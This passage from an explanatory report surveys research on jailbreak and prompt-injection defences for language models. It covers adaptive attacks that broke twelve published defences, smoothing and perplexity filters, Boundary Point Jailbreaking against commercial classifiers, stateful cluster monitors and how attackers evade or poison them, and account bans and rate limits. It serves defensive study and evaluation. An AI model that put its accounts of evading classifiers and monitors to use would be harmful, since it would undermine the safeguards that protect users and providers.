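| Llama Guard on prompts | 32% | 33% | 10% | 47% |
| Llama Guard on answers | 24% | 23% | 10% | 28% |
| Jev on answers | 3% | 4% | 1% | 1% |

The perplexity filter made no difference, because the researchers had set it to block only text less probable than any of the original requests, and these searches produce fluent prompts. Llama Guard did much better, and in every case it did at least as well when checking answers as when checking prompts.

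Jev's results look excellent, but the test favoured it. The researchers' own search used Jev as its judge and selected answers that Jev rated as specific and compliant. The filter then blocked answers for those same qualities, so it was almost certain to catch them. The other three searches used different judges, so their low rates are more informative. The comparison also gives no false positive rates, so a filter that blocked many harmless answers would have looked just as good.

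The researchers applied every filter after the searches had ended, to the prompts and answers the searches had chosen. The searches got no feedback from the filters, so they could not change their wording to avoid a block. The test was therefore not adaptive, and the 1% to 4% that got past Jev is a poor guide to how many attacks would succeed in an adaptive test.

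## Why do defences that pass their own tests fail later?

Many defences pass their developers' tests because those tests use attacks that weren't designed against them. Suppose a developer collects 500 known jailbreaks for getting marmalade recipes out of a chatbot, and a new defence blocks 495 of them. The attack success rate on this static test is 1%. But an attacker who can query the system can work out what the five successful prompts have in common, write 50 more like them and keep whichever work best. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed or optimised against a particular defence.

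Researchers often run a search against an undefended model and add the defence only afterwards, as in the October 2026 filter comparison. This can look like an adaptive test, but it isn't one, and *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) treats it as less rigorous than running the search against the defended system itself.

### Twelve defences, attacked again

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and presented the work at USENIX Security, a computer-security conference, in 2026.

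The defences fall into four types:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks trusted text with special delimiters. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside material. RPO adds text that an optimiser has tuned to block known attacks.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate classifiers.
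- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspect text, and treats a failure as a sign that the text has hijacked the model. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes any of the same actions.

Only RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten are meant to stop prompt injection.

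The researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence and, on principle, didn't restrict the attacker's computing power. One automated attacker could send up to 800 queries per test case. Another used reinforcement learning, made 32 sets of five attempts at each case and could read how the defence worked. The search against the filters also received the classifier's confidence score, which an outsider wouldn't normally see. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

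The table compares one standard fixed attack with the adaptive ones. For defences that protect an AI agent, the figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | Type | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | not given | 98% |
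| Circuit Breakers | Training | not given | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | not given | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filtering | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filtering | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filtering | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filtering | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | not given | over 80% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% |

Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, even some that they had adapted to it. Data Sentinel's figure in the table is the attacker's accuracy in making the model do a different task, so it isn't directly comparable. The benchmarks also differ between defences, so the table is not a ranking.

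On another model, GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even with no defence. A developer who used that attack to test any of these defences on GPT-5 Mini would have seen a perfect score and might have credited the defence. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness, but the Spotlighting result looks like an exception. The evidence for this is weak, because the search ran only once per case and its results vary a lot between runs.

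People did at least as well as the programs. Competitors beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in each. That comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario independently and the search had only one run. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

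In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues similarly got past all eight prompt-injection defences they tested, with success rates above 50%.

Together these are strong evidence that developers tested their prompt-injection defences against attacks that were too weak. The evidence on jailbreaks is more limited because it covers only two defences, neither of which resembles the layered systems that large providers now run.

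### What each defence needs to be true

*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) audits six defences that work on the prompt and identifies the assumption behind each. Knowing the assumption helps predict where a defence will fail, because an adaptive attacker can look for prompts that break the assumption.

**Defensive prompting** adds instructions to the conversation, such as a reminder to refuse harmful requests. It fails if the attacker can write a prompt that the model treats as consistent with those instructions, or as more important. It can still do well on fixed prompts. Yin and colleagues, who built the DoubtProbe defence, compared several methods on nine sets of attack prompts. With no defence, an average of 23.7% of attacks succeeded. Two versions of a safety reminder cut this to 11.4% and 9.7%, and an instruction to put safety before helpfulness cut it to 6.0%, though the model then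 refused 5.4% of harmless requests. The gap between these results and RPO's 98% failure rate isn't purely the effect of adaptation, because RPO was tested on a different model and different requests, but it is too large to ignore.

**Safety training** teaches the model itself to refuse, and some versions include examples of jailbreaks. It relies on new attacks resembling those in training. Circuit Breakers failed in every case when the attacker could search for different attacks. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, training against a fixed set of attacks gave little lasting protection. Models became meaningfully more robust only when developers generated new attacks throughout training, and only against the kinds of attack used. OpenAI's training against GPT‑Red follows that approach.

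**Perplexity filters** block prompts whose perplexity is above a threshold. If a language model assigns probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens of a prompt, the perplexity is exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). A prompt whose tokens each have a probability of 0.1 scores 10, and one whose tokens each have a probability of 0.001 scores 1,000. The filter relies on the attacker not using fluent prompts like PAIR's.

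A threshold that suits one collection of text may not suit another. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) set a perplexity filter to flag no more than 0.1% of the harmless text in one collection. In a different collection, the filter flagged 33% of the harmless text and still missed 99% of the jailbreaks.

**Paraphrasing** has a language model rewrite the prompt before the target model sees it. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested this defence early on and warned that the rewritten prompt may have unexpected properties. Suppose someone asks for a marmalade recipe and adds 20 characters of gibberish that stop the model refusing. A paraphrase will probably drop the gibberish. But if the request is part of a story about a jam-maker, a faithful paraphrase will keep the story. The defence relies on the attack depending on exact wording, and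 a paraphraser that preserves meaning well will also preserve a disguise that lies in the meaning.

### Random changes and a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) did test their defence, *SmoothLLM*, adaptively. They noticed that changing 10% of the characters in an attack's gibberish could cut the attack's success rate below 1%. SmoothLLM therefore makes *N* copies of each prompt, changes a few random characters in each, and gets the model's answer to every copy. A judge decides whether each answer is a jailbreak, and the system returns an answer that matches the majority verdict.

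If each altered copy independently gets a safe answer with probability *α*, the chance that the vote comes out safe is

Σ C(*N*, *t*) *α*ᵗ (1 − *α*)^(*N* − *t*), summed from *t* = ⌈*N*/2⌉ to *N*,

where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. With five copies and *α* = 0.8, the system is safe about 94% of the time, which is better than any single copy. But suppose the attack is a fluent story that survives a few typing errors, so that *α* is only 0.3. The vote is then safe just 16% of the time, which is worse than using one altered copy. Voting amplifies whichever outcome is more common.

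Robey and colleagues proved a guarantee for SmoothLLM, but it holds only for attacks that fail once a certain number of characters change. In their tests on two open-weight models, SmoothLLM cut the success rate of a gibberish attack from 98% on one and 51% on the other to below 1% on both. They then optimised that attack against a close stand-in for SmoothLLM, and it did no better. This was a real adaptive test, but the attack still searched for gibberish, so they did not test the assumption that changing enough characters makes an attack fail.

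Fluent attacks did better against SmoothLLM and perplexity filters. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), PAIR succeeded on an average of 21% of requests to four models when SmoothLLM protected them, and on 36% when a perplexity filter did. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested its search on three newer reasoning models. The search succeeded as often with a perplexity filter as without one, and at least 75% of the time against SmoothLLM.

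*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the random typing errors with changes that preserve meaning, such as paraphrases, and votes over the results. This damages ordinary prompts less, but disguises that survive a paraphrase become a problem again.

It is also unclear how much SmoothLLM worsens a model for ordinary users. Robey and colleagues found that one version lowered a model's accuracy on a set of everyday reasoning questions from 76.7% to 70.3%. In Yin and colleagues' comparison, SmoothLLM refused about 96% of harmless requests and took about 14 times as long as the undefended model. It let through only 0.4% of attacks, but a defence that refuses nearly every harmless request would be expected to block most attacks too. The two sets of results differ so much that the way Yin and colleagues set up SmoothLLM may be partly responsible.

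### SALLIE and DoubtProbe

Both of these 2026 proposals report good results, but only DoubtProbe's developers ran a search against their defence.

SALLIE examines the internal activations of a small open-weight model as it processes an input. At each of several layers, it finds the labelled examples with the most similar activations and calculates the share that are malicious. It flags the input if the average share exceeds a threshold. The version with the best overall score caught 1,246 of 1,559 attacks and wrongly flagged 52 of 1,060 harmless inputs. It caught every attack that used an image, but missed 39% of the text jailbreaks.

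These attacks all came from fixed collections. Nobody tried to write prompts that would evade SALLIE, so 39% is closer to a minimum for what a determined attacker could get past it. Results were erratic even on these collections. A version built on a different model caught 99% of the attacks from one source of malicious images but missed all 140 from another, and a search program needs to find only one such gap.

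Most of the published results for DoubtProbe, which looks for content that disappears when a model summarises and reconstructs a request, also came from fixed prompts. But Yin and colleagues also ran three existing search programs against the complete system on 100 harmful requests, allowing roughly 100 to 1,000 queries per request. The programs succeeded on 4%, 10% and 22% of the requests. PAIR was the one that succeeded on 10%, whereas only 4.9% of old PAIR prompts had succeeded when the researchers replayed them.

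This is better evidence than SALLIE's, but it probably still understates the risk. The researchers didn't redesign the searches to exploit how DoubtProbe works, and no human testers took part. The language model that wrote PAIR's prompts dated from 2023. Without matching results for the undefended model, it isn't clear how much of the resistance came from DoubtProbe. Even in the fixed tests, 24.9% of one set of human-written jailbreaks got through, compared with 42.8% with no defence.

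### What a fair test needs

A fair test starts with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what they can see and what counts as success. Without one, a success rate is hard to interpret.

A defence should be tested against an attacker who knows how it works. Cryptographers have followed this principle since the nineteenth century, because designs leak and attackers can often infer them. In one set of tests, the search beat MELON in 76% of cases without information about the defence and in 95% with full details. Keeping the design secret helped a little, but a developer who relied on the lower figure would have underestimated how often attacks could succeed once the design was published.

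Testers should also disclose the search budget in queries, and preferably in time and money. In most of Nasr and colleagues' searches, progress levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, so a test that stopped at ten would have missed many of the successes. Stopping at 800 could reasonably be considered a fair test of that particular program.

Human testers are worth the expense because they find attacks that programs miss. Nasr and colleagues suggest that researchers who can't afford a competition spend some time attacking their own defence by hand, then release it in a form that others can easily attack.

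Any automated judge needs checking. Some of the automated attackers learned to earn high scores without achieving anything, so the researchers verified the successful attacks manually. The threshold for success also affects the results. PAIR's usual rule counts only answers that the judge scores 10 out of 10, and no attack on DoubtProbe reached 10. Yin and colleagues read a sample of answers, found that those scoring 9 were already harmful, and lowered the threshold. Otherwise, they would have reported an attack success rate of 0% instead of 10%.

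Finally, the test has to include harmless traffic, with the defence at the same settings used against the attacks. Otherwise a developer can report how many attacks the defence blocks at a strict threshold and how few harmless requests it blocks at a lenient one.

A defence that passes all these tests may still be weak, because they show only that particular attackers, with particular resources, failed to break it.

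### What is it worth to slow an attacker down?

One objection to this kind of testing is that an attacker with unlimited resources will break any defence, which makes them all look worthless. Nasr and colleagues say they weren't trying to measure how hard each defence was to break. They argue that a defence an attacker can break in a day on a cluster of rented chips shouldn't count as secure in the way good encryption does.

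The objection is partly right, because a defence that takes longer to break is better than one that breaks quickly. But it doesn't excuse most of these 12 defences, because their attackers needed far less than unlimited resources. In the tests on AI agents, successful searches typically took about 110 queries or fewer, whatever the combination of model and defence. The next table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

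| Defence | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 14 | 73% |
| MELON | 20 | 58% |
| PromptGuard | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 46 | 39% |

The medians leave out cases that the search never solved, so they understate the protection, especially for PIGuard. Even so, Spotlighting barely slowed the attacker. PIGuard slowed it the most, but also stopped the agent from doing about half of its useful work. PromptGuard looks like the best compromise, because it delayed the attacker modestly and had little effect on users.

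A defence that delays one attacker may not delay another, however. In the human competition, a larger share of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard than without it on five of six models. MELON had only a small effect on the search, but it cut the success rate of people attacking Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on from 11.1% of submissions to 0.4%. These rates are rough, since each comparison used a single scenario and the prizes encouraged people to keep shortening prompts that already worked.

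SmoothLLM also increases the provider's computing load, since it runs the model on several copies of every prompt. With ten copies of each, a service that received a million prompts a day would have to produce ten million answers. Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker still carries most of the computing burden, needing about 256,000 queries to produce one string of gibberish, while the defence runs the model 20 times or fewer per prompt. But the attacker can reuse that string, whereas the provider must repeat the defence for every prompt from every user. An attacker could also switch to a fluent search such as PAIR, which needs only a few dozen queries.

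Making attacks harder has some value, provided that someone measures how much harder, for which attackers, and how much the defence burdens everyone else. Anthropic's tests of its classifiers, which recorded the hours and queries needed to find each serious jailbreak, came closer to this than most academic tests have.

The attack needed 13 queries with no defence and 46 against PIGuard. At a cent per query, the extra 33 would cost an attacker 33 cents. They matter much more if failed attempts have consequences. If a jailbreak search needed the same numbers of queries and the provider closed any account after 20 failures, the 13-query search would finish on its first account, while the 46-query search would need three.

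## Can a provider detect the search itself?

A provider can often detect a jailbreak search, because a program that learns from failure has to fail many times, and its failed prompts tend to resemble one another. An honest user may word a question clumsily and have it blocked, but is much less likely to send five hundred variations of it in an afternoon and have most of them blocked.

Suppose a filter blocks 1% of an honest user's prompts and 50% of a search program's. Each block multiplies the odds that an account is running a search by 50, and each allowed prompt roughly halves them. After ten prompts, five of them blocked, the odds are about ten million times higher. Even if only one account in a million runs searches, this account is about ten times as likely to be running a search as not.

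The calculation treats each block as independent, which is wrong for honest users. A chemist whose question the filter wrongly blocks may rephrase it four times and get four more blocks. A run of blocks is therefore a good reason to review an account, but not to close it automatically.

### A search that needed only one bit

The strongest argument for monitoring the whole search comes from a UK AI Security Institute paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., February 2026). It describes Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ), an automated search whose only feedback is whether a classifier blocked each prompt. BPJ found universal jailbreaks for two of the strongest defences then in public use, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated black-box attack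 that had beaten its classifiers.

BPJ needed about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers, which cost $330, and 800,000 against OpenAI's, which cost $210. Those prices would deter almost nobody, but the searches also set off a very large number of flags. The researchers used accounts exempt from bans, and they expect that ordinary accounts would have been closed. Their result is strong evidence that an automated search can beat a classifier that checks one exchange at a time, but much weaker evidence that an outsider could have finished the search.

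An outsider would also have had to build the program. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. The attack targets only the classifier, so the researchers used a separate, human-found jailbreak to get past the model's own refusals. Both companies have since developed countermeasures. The institute doubts that better classifiers alone will be enough and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

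### From pictures to prompts

Researchers first tried this kind of monitoring on image classifiers. An attacker can alter a picture of a dog so that the classifier labels it a cat, even though a person sees no difference. Finding the right alteration usually takes thousands of queries with nearly identical pictures.

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) kept a record of each user's recent pictures. They measured the average distance between a new picture and the 50 most similar ones in the record, and flagged the new picture if that distance fell below a threshold set to flag about 0.1% of ordinary pictures. Two existing attacks still succeeded every time, but one set off an average of 288 alarms and the other 6,377. If every alarm closes an account, the attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts to get one picture mislabelled.

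However, an attacker with many accounts can use what they learn from one account on the next. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore compared each picture with earlier queries from all users. It detected most attacks within two to six queries. When it rejected every query it detected, even attackers who continued after being detected had a 0% success rate, compared with 78% to 100% under the 2019 method. Researchers later broke both defences with an attack adapted to them.

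How well similarity alone identifies a search depends on what honest users send. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, ran the Blacklight detector on 117,577 photographs of landmarks, 10,000 small pictures of everyday objects and animals, and 4,890 voice commands, and it produced no false matches. These were collections of separate items, but some honest users send long runs of nearly identical pictures, for example from a fixed security camera. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that Blacklight flagged every sequence of harmless but very similar pictures in its test.

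Both problems are worse for text. An attacker can completely reword a prompt without changing its purpose, so a monitor has to compare meanings instead of pixels or letters. Honest users also often ask the same things. In a single week in August, thousands of people may ask why their jam hasn't set. A chatbot monitor therefore has to find similar prompts and then assess whether the group as a whole looks harmful.

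### How a cluster monitor works

Sabolić and colleagues define the difference between the two kinds of defence formally. Let *x*ₜ be the query that arrives at step *t*. A stateless defence makes a decision *C*(*x*ₜ), which is 1 for a block and 0 otherwise, and earlier queries have no effect on it. A stateful defence makes a decision *C*ₛ(*x*ₜ, *S*ₜ₋₁), where *S*ₜ₋₁ is its record of the traffic so far. It then updates the record by a rule *U*:

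*S*ₜ = *U*(*S*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

The record *S*₀ starts empty. A stateful defence can allow a request for a marmalade recipe on Monday and reject the same request on Tuesday, because the record has changed.

In a cluster monitor, the record is a set of groups of similar queries. The version that Sabolić and colleagues tested works alongside an ordinary classifier, which still judges every query separately. The monitor handles each query as follows:

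1. An embedding model turns the query into a vector, placing queries with similar meanings close together.
2. The monitor compares this vector with the average vector of each existing group. The query joins the closest group if their cosine similarity is at least 0.6, and otherwise starts a new group.
3. When a group reaches five different queries, a second classifier, which is a language model, reads them together and decides whether they amount to an attack.
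4. If it decides that they do, the monitor blocks the group and every later query that joins it.

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers and the average for a group of marmalade requests was (1, 0). A new query at (0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of 0.8 and join the group, while one at (0.28, 0.96) would have a similarity of 0.28 and start a new one. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the comparison works the same way.

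The second classifier reads at most eight queries from a group, starting with any that the ordinary classifier blocked. If it finds the group harmless, it reviews the group again once the group has slightly more than doubled, so the reviews come at 5, 11, 23 and 47 queries, and so on. A harmless group that grew to a million different queries would need only 18 reviews. With so few reviews, it is practical to use a stronger model for the second classifier than for the first.

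If the similarity threshold is too low, the monitor puts unrelated harmless queries into large groups, and the second classifier flags more of them by mistake. If the threshold is too high, the monitor splits an attack's queries into many small groups that never reach five queries.

### Tasks divided between accounts

Sabolić and colleagues adapted their monitor from the one in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026). The original was meant to catch people who split a cyberattack into innocent-looking tasks and give each task to an AI agent on a different account. That paper cites a 2025 case in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against thirty victims. Anthropic identified the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

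Brown and colleagues built an attack of this kind to test defences. A standard monitor, which reads one agent's conversation at a time, caught it a fifth as often as it caught earlier agent attacks.

The paper's own monitor gives every request a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and groups similar conversations across all users. It calls a second model if one request is fairly suspicious, or if a group has accumulated enough moderately suspicious ones. Suppose a standard monitor refuses any request that scores above 0.9, and four accounts each send a related request that scores 0.6. The standard monitor would refuse none of them, but a stateful monitor can add the scores to get 2.4 and send the group for review.

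The researchers hid their attacks among harmless conversations, most of them with coding agents, and compared the two monitors at several settings. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
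| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The stateful monitor did better in each comparison and caught attacks about 30% earlier. It added almost no delay to about 99% of requests because the second model rarely had to run.

But these false positive rates would be very hard to accept in a public chatbot. At 1.47%, the monitor would wrongly refuse 147,000 of every 10 million harmless conversations, and it would still miss about a third of the campaigns. These errors are partly due to the test, which used a small general-purpose model and a deliberately strict policy on cybersecurity. A more serious concern is that the monitor's advantage shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew, and a large provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

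### Two months of red teaming

Six red-teamers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions, under 1,159 user identities. Unlike a real attacker, they could see the suspicion scores and which group each request had been assigned to, and could clear the monitor's memory whenever they liked.

The exercise exposed two weaknesses. Red-teamers could sometimes delay the review by scattering one attack across neighbouring groups, and ambiguous requests stayed in the monitor's memory too long, which caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues responded by having the monitor consult several related groups at once, remove duplicates and show the second model the most suspicious requests first.

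The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, which it wasn't designed to do. People who found a promising jailbreak reused variants of it in new sessions and under new identities, so the second model could see several versions side by side. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off. This is good evidence that information from other sessions helped beyond just giving the monitor more text to read.

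Some red-teamers tried to mislead the second model directly, and the monitor caught 528 of 644 such sessions (82%). The design kept changing during the two months, so that figure doesn't measure how well the final version would do. Brown and colleagues accept that a determined attacker could still hide enough evidence to complete part of a task.

### Thirty-five forbidden requests

Sabolić and colleagues' November 2026 study was the first to test a cluster monitor against automated jailbreak searches. They chose 35 forbidden requests from a public benchmark, mostly ones that had been difficult for BPJ. This favoured the defence, since a longer search leaves more similar queries to find. BPJ could send up to 250,000 queries per request, while PAIR, in which a language model rewrites each failed prompt, could send up to 9,600.

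The monitor cut the success rates of the two searches mentioned earlier from 77% to 0% (BPJ) and from 80% to 9% (PAIR) by leaving them nothing to learn from. BPJ also failed on ten easier requests, and the monitor flagged its group within the first five queries each time.

The monitor cut the success rate from 60% to 11% even for a program that wrote many prompts without learning from earlier ones. So it not only takes away feedback but also hinders repeated guessing, as long as the guesses resemble one another.

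PAIR's 9% success rate depended on how well the researchers had tuned the attack. An improved version succeeded on about 26% of requests, and on 49% with ten times the budget. Better instructions for the ordinary classifier then cut the improved version's success rate to 0%, without increasing false positives on harmless queries. The initial 9% is therefore only a rough guide to how attackers and defenders would fare, because either side can improve with fairly little effort.

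Attacks adapted to the monitor succeeded on up to 100% of the requests. One adapted attack succeeded on 94% against a more elaborate monitor, which had also stopped ordinary BPJ completely.

The fall from 77% to 0% is thus good evidence that the monitor stops searches that aren't designed to evade it, but poor evidence that it would stop an attacker who expects it. Better-equipped monitors might still detect the adapted attacks. The two in the study had only the text of the queries, without account information, and used general-purpose models instead of classifiers trained for the job. The ordinary classifier may also still block many of an adapted search's queries, and a provider could count those blocks by account, payment method or network address. The study didn't test whether that would be enough.

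### What the monitor has to get right

A cluster monitor has to group an attack's queries, identify the group as harmful and avoid flagging harmless users. Sabolić and colleagues showed that a determined attacker can target each of these requirements.

Grouping queries is difficult because the attacker writes the text that the monitor sorts. The more elaborate monitor compared queries by their wording, a neutral summary of what each asked for, and a safety model's internal representation of each. It also arranged groups into larger families so that it could block a whole family at once. This should make it harder to scatter an attack across groups, but it wasn't enough. Monitors that link queries by something other than their content, such as timing or shared payment details, might have different weaknesses.

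Judging a group of requests is easier in one respect, because eight variations of a suspicious request provide more evidence than a single request. But the second classifier is also a language model that reads text written by the attacker, so it can be attacked too. A provider should test it with groups of requests written to deceive it, as Brown's red-teamers did.

Avoiding blocks on harmless users looks like the hardest of the three. Even with no attack under way, the cluster monitor in the November study blocked 3.5% of harmless queries, compared with 0.35% for the ordinary classifier alone. The researchers expect a higher rate in real use because they had removed borderline prompts from their harmless traffic.

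The monitor's errors also affect many users at once. If it wrongly blocks a group of questions about setting jam, it keeps refusing everyone who asks a similar question. An attacker might cause such errors on purpose to make the defence too unpopular to keep. In one test, 250 hostile queries, about 0.1% of all traffic, raised the false positive rate by 5.2 percentage points.

Much of this damage comes from blocking the whole group automatically. A provider could instead use a flagged group to decide which accounts to examine, and apply stricter checks only to accounts that had contributed many blocked queries. Harmless users who asked something similar would then notice nothing. However, the search could continue until the review was finished.

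### Limits, bans and identity checks

A rate limit caps the number of queries an account can send in a given time. At 1,000 queries a day, BPJ's 660,000 queries would take one account almost two years, but a hundred accounts could send them in a week. A limit is even less effective against PAIR, which needed only a few dozen queries per success in its original tests. It can also hinder a business that sends its customers' traffic through one account. Eykholt and colleagues suggest tightening limits only after a suspicious pattern appears, which would spare most users, but they didn't test this. None of these studies measured how a rate limit changes the success of a jailbreak search.

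Eykholt and colleagues compare an account ban to a website locking a user out after several wrong passwords, and complain that researchers studying attacks usually let the attacker keep guessing. If a classifier flagged half of BPJ's 660,000 queries and the provider closed each account after 100 flags, the search would use up 3,300 accounts. The best direct evidence that bans raise an attacker's costs is still Chen and colleagues' 2019 count of alarms for image classifiers. For jailbreaks, Davies and colleagues only predict that bans would follow.

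Banning an account immediately also reveals which query triggered the ban. Chen and colleagues suggest waiting for a random number of further queries first. This hides the trigger, but the provider has to keep serving a suspected attacker in the meantime.

A ban slows an attacker only as much as opening another account does. Li and colleagues assume that a banned attacker continues from a new account. Identity checks, such as requiring a valid payment card or phone number, make new accounts more expensive. If each one cost an attacker a dollar, the 3,300 accounts in the example would cost $3,300, ten times as much as BPJ's queries. Stolen or rented accounts might cost less. The checks also burden honest users, some of whom have no suitable card or document. None of these studies tested identity checks against a jailbreak search, so their effect can only be estimated from calculations like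 this one.

Less informative refusals have had more testing. The FORK experiments showed that a fixed refusal message can deny an attacker useful hints. But BPJ needed only the fact that a prompt was blocked, which a provider can't hide without misleading honest users.

A provider may be able to make blocks less reliable as feedback. Davies and colleagues report a preliminary finding from Anthropic that randomly using one of two similar classifiers may make BPJ harder, even though the attack can beat each of them separately. A plausible reason is that a prompt could then pass either because it was better or because it met the more lenient classifier, and the search program has no way to distinguish the two. Davies and colleagues give no figures for the finding, so the idea is promising but not yet well supported.

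All these measures assume that the search takes place on the provider's own system. An attacker can also develop prompts against an open-weight model or another company's product and bring over only the finished ones. Yin and colleagues' trained attacker, for example, often succeeded within ten attempts against a model it had not been trained against. Monitoring can do little about a search run elsewhere, so a provider still needs classifiers that work well on single exchanges.

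### The privacy cost

A stateful defence has to store users' queries, and most of those users did nothing wrong. People ask chatbots about their health, their marriages and their legal troubles. Chen and colleagues warned in 2019 that storing queries for longer than necessary creates a privacy risk. Linking queries across accounts adds to that risk, because a reviewer can end up reading one person's private question only because it resembles a stranger's.

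Image monitors could avoid storing the pictures themselves. Chen and colleagues stored a compressed numerical version of each picture, while Li and colleagues stored only one-way hashes. These are short codes that can be compared with each other but are designed so that the original picture can't feasibly be recovered from them.

This is harder with language, because the second classifier needs text as input. The simpler monitor in the November study kept up to 256 queries per group as ordinary text. In the more elaborate one, the models that judged groups received only summaries. That reduces what a reviewer learns, but a faithful summary still reveals an embarrassing question. Embeddings aren't anonymous either, because they are designed to preserve meaning.

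Deleting query records sooner protects users' privacy but helps patient attackers. Li and colleagues propose clearing the record every day or two, which would let an attacker start again after each reset. In Eykholt and colleagues' tests, a detector that stored only the last 50 queries stopped most ordinary searches but failed against attackers who spaced their attempts far enough apart. Identity checks make this trade-off harder because they attach a real name to the record.

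A provider could reasonably compromise by deleting most text quickly, keeping it longer only for groups that the second classifier has flagged, and strictly limiting who can read what it keeps. But none of these studies measured how much privacy users lose, or how much detection a provider would give up by keeping less, so it is hard to say how long a provider should keep the record.

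## How well do deployed systems hold?

Outside testers have jailbroken almost every commercial AI system they have examined closely. The time they needed ranged from ten minutes for one product to most of a working day for another.

### Ten minutes or seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute has tested leading companies' models since November 2023. In December 2025 it reported that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information that was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would have given.

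The institute compared two unnamed leading models, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, to show how far defences had come. Its experts took ten minutes to get the first model to help with biological misuse, using a publicly known jailbreak. The second took them more than seven hours, and they had to invent a new jailbreak. The institute expects a beginner would need far longer. The comparison is good evidence that a company can make its product much harder to break, but weak evidence of an industry-wide trend, because it covers only two models. The institute also found that basic jailbreaks anyone could find still worked on some very recent systems.

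More capable models weren't reliably more secure. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, with how well they withstood attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The competition tested AI agents, so the figure may differ for ordinary chatbots.

Davies, who works on the institute's jailbreak tests, says his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The model was equally intelligent in both cases, so the difference probably came from defences its developer had built specifically for biology.

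The UK AI Security Institute's main later result is BPJ, the automated search that got past classifiers at both Anthropic and OpenAI. When the institute published BPJ in February 2026, it had still jailbroken every model it had tested.

### What it means to hold

In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI tested four current models and found no universal jailbreak for two of them. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of June 29, and Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 in the week of July 13, all through the companies' developer APIs.

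A program made 1,000 attacks by combining known techniques at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations. Each attack was a fixed script with a slot for the harmful request. The requests covered chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

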